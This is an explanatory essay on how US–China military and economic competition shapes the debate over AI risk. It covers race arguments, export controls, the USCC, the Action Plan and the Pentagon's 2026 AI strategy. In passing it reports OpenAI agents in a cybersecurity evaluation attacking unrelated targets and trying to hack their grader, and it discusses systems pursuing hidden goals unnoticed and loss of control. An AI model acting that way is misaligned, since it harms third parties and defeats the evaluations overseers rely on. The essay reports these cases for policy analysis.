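# National security and military competition in the debate over AI risk

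## What the dispute is about and how it began

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, while many of the people who build it warn that the most advanced systems could escape human control. A developer that takes the time to test a system thoroughly, or holds it back until engineers understand how it behaves, may fall behind a rival that skips those steps. States face the same risk. The debate over national security and AI risk is about what a government should do when caution could let a rival get ahead. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

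An exchange in September 2026 shows the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. President Donald Trump replied a day later that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium (an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of AI development) without losing its edge to China.

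Neither side in that exchange wanted China to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Qi, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who conclude that both American camps want to contain China. That reading serves Beijing's interests, but it is partly right. Much of the American dispute is about how much of its lead the United States would lose by being cautious, and whether keeping that lead is worth the danger.

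People who favor speed usually argue that a country must not slow AI development for safety, because a rival would then overtake it. This race argument depends on several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. The rival has to be racing, and has to keep going if its competitor slows. Coming first has to bring a lasting advantage. The rival's victory has to be worse than the added risk of a disaster that could harm both sides. And the two sides must be unable to make a deal and verify each other's compliance.

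### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. There is no agreed test for either, which makes these thresholds difficult to write into a treaty or an ultimatum.

Since September 2026, the US administration has used "super intelligence" to refer to AI in general, which has made the term harder to use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, described a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews, from CNBC, 2026). The dialogue covers how each country tests advanced models before release and how the two governments communicate about serious incidents. It does not commit either country to slow down, and its name does not imply a forecast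 of machines far beyond human ability.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train a modern model by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and the model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. The damage was minimal. Loss of control is the far worse outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them.

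A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the idea in the AI debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the usual account, the advantage comes from an intelligence explosion, rapid self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its systems take over most AI research. Its progress accelerates first, so its lead in capability grows even if it stays only six months ahead. It then uses its systems for weapons, cyber operations and industry, and its rivals do not have time to respond. Critics dispute every step of this argument, but if it is right, a small lead is worth taking large risks for.

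In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond in kind. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage over defense and where nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, since the same data center can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Two countries can also see the same measure very differently, as with chip restrictions. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions so that the United States holds its technological edge, whereas a Global Times editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook", as reported in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

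### Domination, war and loss of control

Participants in the debate weigh three dangers against one another, and these differ in who would cause them and who would suffer.

Some people fear that a hostile state would deliberately use AI to dominate its rivals, whether through outright military superiority or through a slower accumulation of economic and intelligence power. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (quoted in Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). There is a similar fear in China. According to KPBS, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

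Competition over AI can lead to war even without superintelligence or a failure of alignment. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may strike while it still can. Sabotage of a data center may draw retaliation, and military systems that act faster than their commanders can follow may start a battle because of a misreading. The steps a country takes to avoid domination can therefore make war more likely.

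Loss of control can happen without an enemy, and it is the danger that national borders do least to contain. A country's own care in developing AI gives it little protection if a system built elsewhere escapes human control. Some people conclude that the most careful developer should reach advanced AI first and use it for defense. Others conclude that care on one side is useless unless both sides slow down.

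Fears of domination and of loss of control also depend on opposite assumptions about the technology. A rival can dominate through AI only if alignment works well enough that its systems do what it wants. Anyone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore worry somewhat less that a reckless rival will win and more that it will cause an accident, and the reverse is true for anyone who thinks alignment is fairly easy. I think many arguments in both camps that seem to be about China are partly about how hard alignment is.

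### From China's 2017 plan to the Biden memorandum

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, two months after a program from the British company DeepMind beat the world's top-ranked Go player. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set targets for China to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. American readers mostly remembered these dates, but the plan also called for closer ties between civilian and military research, and for laws, ethical norms and safety assessment.

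In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. It wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but proposed that the United States affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Its safety concerns were mostly about unreliable systems in the field, and it paid little attention to the risk of an AGI beyond human control.

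Policy then moved from speeding up the United States to slowing China down. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department imposed export controls (legal limits on selling or giving access to technology abroad) on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls targeted compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. The official reasons were Chinese military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the controls were announced.

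ChatGPT brought the safety debate to a wide public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Schmidt objected within weeks that a pause would simply benefit China. Amodei also thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, but for a different reason: the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra months would have been wasted.

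The leading laboratories did not pause. In May 2023, though, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of the firms competing hardest had now publicly endorsed the claim that the competition might end in catastrophe.

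The Biden administration tried to address both concerns in one policy. Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to talk about AI risk, and officials met in Geneva the following May. On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its three objectives were for the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for it. Biden warned in the memorandum that the government risked losing ground to competitors if it failed to act with "responsible speed".

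The memorandum gave the central role in safety to the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their developers released them. Testers would examine whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the making of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The last two brought a concern close to loss of control into national security policy. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. But the testing of companies' models was voluntary. The institute could report a danger to a developer and recommend a remedy, but it had no power under the memorandum to stop a release.

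Sullivan presented the document at the National War College in Washington and denied that safety and speed were at odds. He argued that uncertainty makes people cautious, so officers who trust a system will adopt it sooner, and he gave the example of early railroads, which ran faster once they had safety standards. He also warned that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that rivals were unlikely to observe the same principles. His railroad argument is a good one about adoption, but it does not address the harder case Amodei raised in September 2026, in which developers cannot yet make the next model safe and the only remedy is to wait.

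Other critics wanted faster and more decisive action. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the Biden administration had not done enough to maintain and extend America's lead. He said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within US control.

### Six positions

By late 2026 most participants held a view close to one of six positions. Some opponents of a slowdown do not accept the dilemma. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, regards the risks as overblown, and Trump has called the alarm "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Johnson concedes that AI needs some guardrails but still gives priority to the edge over China. The Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), under Pete Hegseth, wants troops to have AI quickly and accepts some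 risk from imperfect systems.

Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei would combine that lead with a slower pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists chip restrictions and a ban on unauthorized distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) among his measures against China.

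This view can overlap with support for a joint slowdown. Amodei was also among more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories who asked Washington in July 2026 to support an international effort to pace AI, as reported in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centers. He argues that self-improving AI needs huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it.

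Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that the contest will be short and decisive. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he asks why Amodei's date for the arrival of transformative AI has moved to 2028 from the 2026 or 2027 he gave in January 2025.

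| Position | What it fears most | What it recommends | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | China takes the lead in AI | Build fast under light regulation | Trump, Johnson |
| Accepting risk to speed up military AI | An enemy fields AI sooner | Put new models into military use quickly and tolerate some failures | The Department of War under Hegseth |
| Keeping a lead and spending it on safety | Authoritarian states build powerful AI first, or developers lose control in the rush | Tighten export controls, guard models against theft, use the margin to slow down and test | Amodei, Anthropic, Chhabra |
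| Slowing down together | Loss of control, whoever builds the system | Negotiate limits that both countries can verify | Wenger in Continuations, the Future of Life Institute |
| Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage | One state's bid for superintelligence, whether it succeeds or escapes control | Make clear that rivals will disable such a project | Hendrycks, Schmidt, Wang |
| Doubting the race | Policy that rests on a false picture of a short contest with one winner | Test the assumptions and attend to how widely each economy adopts AI over decades | Ding in ChinAI |

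## The case for racing

Set out in full, the argument for racing has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon, within years rather than generations.
2. It gives its first holder a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian rival, in practice China, would misuse that advantage.
4. The rival will not stop, whatever the United States does.
5. So slowing down is worse than accepting the extra risk of going fast.

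The conclusion also depends on how much safety a country gives up by hurrying, which the four premises above don't cover. Someone could accept all four and still think that a rushed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, in which case coming first is worth nothing. Few of the politicians who make the argument estimate how much safety would be lost.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, separates the premise about decisive advantage into several claims. An AI that confers world domination might be possible in principle, but the United States might not be able to build it in the time available. American domination might or might not be good. Even if it were good and achievable, pursuing it might provoke other countries so much that another policy would serve American values better. He complains that advocates usually argue only about whether to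 race and treat the other claims as background assumptions.

Mateusz also notes that the strong version of the argument, which claims that the winner would settle the future of the world, became prominent only in 2024. He credits this mainly to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a longer series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman had warned that regulation could slow American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress". This was an ordinary argument about competitiveness, of the kind that lobbyists make about steel or cars.

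### Aschenbrenner's version

In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner suggests that AGI will arrive around 2027. He expects an intelligence explosion to follow, with billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. Military research would then advance by decades within a few years.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft were enough to produce that result, and Iraq could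 understand all of the coalition's weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because each of those years would bring so much more progress.

Unlike Iraq in the Gulf War, China has nuclear weapons, but Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Improved sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He writes that a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. These are conjectures about weapons nobody has built, and he admits that unknown obstacles could slow these developments.

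He rated China's best models in 2024 as comparable to those of the second tier of American laboratories, but argued that China had a clear way to catch up, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and he expected power to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. Huawei's AI chips gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but he thought a determined state could afford the extra expense. American algorithms might be worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times more compute, but he considered security at the laboratories so weak that China could steal them, or copy a finished model outright.

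Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Past tyrannies fell to coups, revolts and the deaths of their leaders, but robotic soldiers and police would not mutiny, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He says his objection does not rest on the superiority of American values. He is unsure what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. He concedes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but he thinks its record makes it unwise to rely on that.

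Unlike most politicians who use the race argument, he takes the alignment problem seriously. He expects that developers may have to stop for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute from making systems more capable to making them safe. He argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". It would then almost certainly rush ahead for fear that China was about to do the same, and he thinks even a narrow victory would probably be ruinous.

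He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither gained much by cheating. A world with almost no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, since a secret crash program could overturn the balance. An AI agreement would be similarly unstable if a few months' lead could be decisive. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept American safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

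Some of Aschenbrenner's own predictions weaken the case for his plan. He expects the Chinese leadership to "wake up" to AGI as the American effort becomes visible, so the effort meant to secure a safe lead would also prompt China to try to close it. He also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike on the leader's data centers.

Aschenbrenner's distinction between a long lead and a short one is also an argument against racing if the lead is already short. In September 2026 Global Times cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A gap in benchmark scores does not translate directly into months, and a Chinese state newspaper has an interest in citing the smallest figure available. But anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning and believes that figure should conclude that the United States is near the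 two-month case, where racing is most dangerous. Aschenbrenner himself would lengthen the lead by tightening security at the laboratories and keeping the data centers in the United States.

### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

Five months after his essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) adopted the idea of a race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, and it can only advise. Its annual report of November 19, 2024, made 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that AGI was at the top of the list.

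The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *Recommendations* lists two specific measures, neither of which concerns the safety of what the program would build. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets urgent defense orders go ahead of other customers' orders.

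The evidence for a race was thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. In Mateusz's summary, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent, since the United States began it in fear of a German bomb and finished it after learning that Germany had no serious program.

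In 2025 the commission applied the same reasoning to quantum computing, where it thought being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". It added in a parenthesis that the leader in AI would gain an advantage in intelligence and targeting that would likely persist. It also wanted Chinese customers to rent the more powerful exportable chips through the cloud instead of buying them, from providers who had to check their identity and report suspicious use.

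By 2026 the commission's work was mostly about chips, data and the use of AI across the economy. In March a staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), warned that open models need less compute to deploy, so China can gather industrial data from its factories without relying much on the best hardware. Even successful controls on training compute might then not stop China from building advantages in its physical economy. In August the commission published a study of data as a strategic asset. Vice Chair Mike Kuiken called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile article on the Chinese news site Guancha that relays a Reuters report. The commission argued that American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was collecting business and factory data that web crawlers can't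 reach.

The annual report followed on November 18, with 30 recommendations. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on data and another on China's bid to control AI technology "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, lists the main proposals on AI:

- Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change them) would need independent security assessments and time-limited permits for designated uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security.
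- Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.
- A new "American data initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data.

The commission also found that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that export controls were keeping it behind (Stan, 2026, *US report*, The Next Web). Chinese companies had gotten around the controls by remotely using Nvidia chips in data centers in third countries, including Malaysia. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, citing CNBC, reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule against this the day before the commission's report came out.

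These proposals fit a decades-long contest over chips, factory data and market share rather than the race to AGI that the commission described in 2024. A race to AGI has an end point, and coming second might be fatal, whereas the longer contest gives the side that falls behind time to recover. Such a contest justifies spending and trade restrictions, but it gives much less reason to risk catastrophe for a lead of a few months.

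### Vance, the institutes and the Action Plan

The Trump administration made speed its general policy in its first week. An executive order of January 23, 2025, set a goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", three days after Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned European governments against heavy regulation and against cheap technology from authoritarian states that might later use it for leverage. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

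Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

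The work changed less than the new names suggest, and both bodies still tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. But the American body, which Biden had made central to his safety policy, now partly served the competition. It took on the job of assessing foreign systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies, and that autumn it published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and security.

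The White House set out the full program in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It proposed more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Agencies were to remove rules that slow AI development and could steer funds away from states with burdensome AI laws. The government would speed up permits for data centers and power plants, help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and tighten enforcement of chip export controls. *Winning the Race* argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

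The plan also covers some of the concerns that safety researchers raise. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes such models hard to trust in defense, and it calls for research into understanding and controlling them. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. However, the plan does not make the release of a model depend on the results of any of this work.

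Harvard Kennedy School students debated the resulting policy in March 2026, as described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. The team defending it argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that winning a race is not a strategy, because a country can have the best models and still be less secure if those models help attackers faster than its institutions can adapt. Both teams accepted the need for fast development. Participants also noted that the Action Plan consists mostly of recommendations. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, names officials responsible for each task and gives them deadlines.

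### The economic case

Many supporters of racing never mention superintelligence, and their argument does not depend on it. AI could raise productivity across the economy, so a country that holds AI back gives up growth and the tax revenue that would fund its military. Companies that sell AI abroad tend to set the technical standards that others build on, and customers who have built their products around one supplier find it hard to switch.

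Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. They predict that China will dominate most of the advanced industries on which national power depends unless Western policy changes seriously. They want the United States to slow China's progress as well as improve its own.

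The most detailed evidence concerns open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. The government later paid billions to remove it.

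*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, an American service that sends customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Traffic was measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It also reports that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The coding company Anysphere built its own model on one from the Chinese firm Moonshot, and Airbnb told investigators that it valued the freedom to adapt open models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

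OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so the 60 percent probably overstates the Chinese share of paid use in the whole economy. But the data leave out companies that run free models on their own machines. Uren finds the committees' security warnings "a bit handwavy" and thinks the greater danger is that American laboratories lose on price. He favors the recommendation to build a good American open-weight alternative.

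That remedy has little to do with speed at the frontier. Chinese developers win these customers with models that are slightly weaker and far cheaper, and a company choosing software for its help desk does not need superintelligence. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise describes China as competing on the deployment of AI instead. If so, the United States could delay its most dangerous systems for testing without losing many of these customers, and racing to superintelligence might not keep them. The growth argument applies more directly to a slowdown, since a pause would postpone the benefits of stronger models, though postponing them is a smaller loss than never getting them.

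### The replies of September 2026

When Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, the administration and its allies answered with the race argument, but they differed on who should be responsible for AI safety. Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium and, according to Global Times, which cites Reuters, said that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought laboratories should answer for what they create, so long as the country stayed ahead, which leaves room for liability. Axios reported that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

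The argument also troubles people who reject its conclusion. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. In Beijing, telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua voiced the reverse worry, telling Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Each side believed the other would not stop and could cite the other's statements as evidence.

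On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" in the administration's broad sense. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for these measures. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

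The accord let the government respond to the alarm without slowing AI development. A company could keep every promise in it and still train its next model as fast as before. Outside auditors may still matter, because they could give the public and Congress evidence that a particular system is unsafe. But the accord doesn't require anyone to stop when an auditor finds a problem.

### The trade-off as an inequality

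The premises lead to the conclusion only if the numbers come out right. Suppose a government compares racing with slowing down and cares about two bad outcomes: a rival that dominates the world through AI, and a catastrophe such as loss of control. The expected harm of each policy is the chance of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is, added together. Racing has the lower expected harm only if

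**(fall in the chance of rival dominance) × (badness of rival dominance) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (badness of catastrophe)**

In an example with invented figures, if the United States slows down, the chance of Chinese dominance is 30 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. If it races, both are 10 percent. Racing therefore cuts the chance of dominance by 20 points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5, so it is the better choice only if catastrophe is less than four times as bad as Chinese dominance.

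The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions, as these further invented cases show.

| Assumption | Fall in the chance of rival dominance | Change in the chance of catastrophe | Racing pays if catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 points | up 5 points | less than 4 times as bad |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 20 points | up 1 point | less than 20 times as bad |
| China is not seeking superintelligence | 4 points | up 5 points | less than 0.8 times as bad |
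| China speeds up in response | 10 points | up 10 points | less than equally bad |
| A long American lead makes development safer | 20 points | down 2 points | any number of times as bad |

Supporters think racing greatly reduces the chance that a rival will dominate, because they expect China to pursue superintelligence regardless and the winner to take everything. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, slowing down would do much less harm than supporters believe. Skeptics of decisive advantage reach the same conclusion because they think a lead that does not bring dominance cannot be worth much to either side.

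Of the inputs, supporters disagree most about how much racing raises the chance of catastrophe. Huang and Trump would put the increase near zero. Aschenbrenner thinks it depends on the size of the lead, and he would expect racing with a long enough lead to lower the risk, as in the last row of the table. Critics such as Mateusz count more dangers on this side of the inequality. A race could cause a war between the great powers, and a victorious American government and the companies that built its systems could abuse their power at home. These critics also expect China to respond to the race by cutting corners, so they include the risk from that too.

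How bad human extinction would be compared with a rival's dictatorship is a moral question that intelligence reports will not settle. Extinction would kill the rival's subjects along with everyone else and prevent all future generations from existing. For people who give those generations much weight, it is far more than four times as bad as even a long dictatorship. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could make tyranny permanent, which would make the difference smaller because a permanent dictatorship would also take away most of what the future might have held. That argument fails if tyrannies with AI can still fall, as earlier ones did.

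The inequality also covers only two options, racing and slowing down unilaterally, which are the ones American politicians usually compare. A joint slowdown that each country could verify might lower the chance of catastrophe without raising the chance of rival dominance. If so, it would be better than racing on almost any view of how bad the two outcomes are. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on his judgment that no such agreement could hold.

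## The case for accepting risk to speed up military AI

Most politicians who want to race do not estimate how much safety they would give up. Secretary Pete Hegseth compared the risks without estimating them in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He told his commanders and senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

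Hegseth is arguing for faster adoption of AI rather than faster invention. He wants troops to have new models as soon as companies release them. People who want the laboratories to slow down at the frontier could still agree with the memorandum, as could people who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

### Seven projects and their deadlines

Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, starting with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single accountable leader.

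| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles and support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep US forces ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy becomes a weapon "in hours not years" |
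| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get leading commercial models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

The leaders had six months to demonstrate their projects to the units that would use them, and they report progress every month. Every military department and command had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these. An office that refuses to share data with the department's chief digital and AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also wants each new commercial model running within 30 days of its public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

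Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and the approvals a system needs before it can run on military networks. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Testing and legal requirements remain, and Hegseth wants constant field experiments with feedback within days. But he asks project leaders to report speed of deployment, length of each cycle, amount of use and effect on the mission. He does not ask them to count errors, friendly-fire incidents or harm to civilians. A project leader who stops to investigate a fault will therefore look worse on most of the numbers that superiors see each month.

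Other parts of the department have been more careful. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions that took effect in September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, give it the same kind of review and security testing as human-written code, and have a person approve any change that affects safety.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

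Hegseth never defines alignment, so his sentence can be read in more than one way. If he uses the word as AI researchers do, he is telling commanders to accept systems that will sometimes pursue the wrong goal. He might instead mean that a new tool will fit a unit's tasks and procedures badly at first. He could also mean the values that developers train into their models, since elsewhere in the memorandum he bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose usage policies limit lawful military work. The values reading seems the least likely, because the sentence comes in a passage about how fast the force learns and adopts AI.

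The choice matters because one of the two remaining kinds of failure is harder to notice. If a tool fits badly, its users notice within days and can complain. A system with the wrong goal may pursue it competently and out of sight, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Learning through use is therefore a good way to fix bad fit but works much less well against hidden goals.

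### The military argument at its strongest

AI can shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only minutes after firing, so an army that takes an hour to identify it will strike too late. Defenders have the same problem when dozens of drones arrive at once and a crew can't examine each one in time. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch of the military AI strategy, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

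An adversary may also field such systems first, whatever the United States does. President Trump has claimed that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If so, American restraint would not keep AI off the battlefield, and US troops would face it with less practice.

Armies also learn what a tool is good for mainly by using it. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jammers within weeks because each new model soon meets a countermeasure that developers would not have predicted from laboratory tests. An army may never collect the data it needs to make a system reliable unless it fields the system first.

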